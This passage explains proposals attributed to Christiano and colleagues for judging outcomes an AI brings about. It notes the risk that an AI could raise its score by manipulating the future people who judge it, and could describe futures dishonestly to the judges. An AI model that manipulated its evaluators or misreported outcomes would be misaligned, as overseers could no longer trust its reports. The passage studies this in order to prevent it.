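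This requires the AI to work out what would have happened if an adversary had acted differently, which may be harder than reporting what it knows. Averaging can also give the wrong answer. If most possible mixtures of air would slowly drive people mad, the average judgment would come mostly from people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions close to those in which humans have always lived. They describe the approach as a best guess that needs much more work.

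The AI might also find it easier to make future people feel satisfied than to serve them well. To prevent this, Christiano and colleagues would have people in one possible future judge a different one, which the AI would describe to them. The AI then couldn't improve its score by manipulating the people in the future being judged. But the judges might not share those people's preferences, and they would depend on the AI for an honest description.
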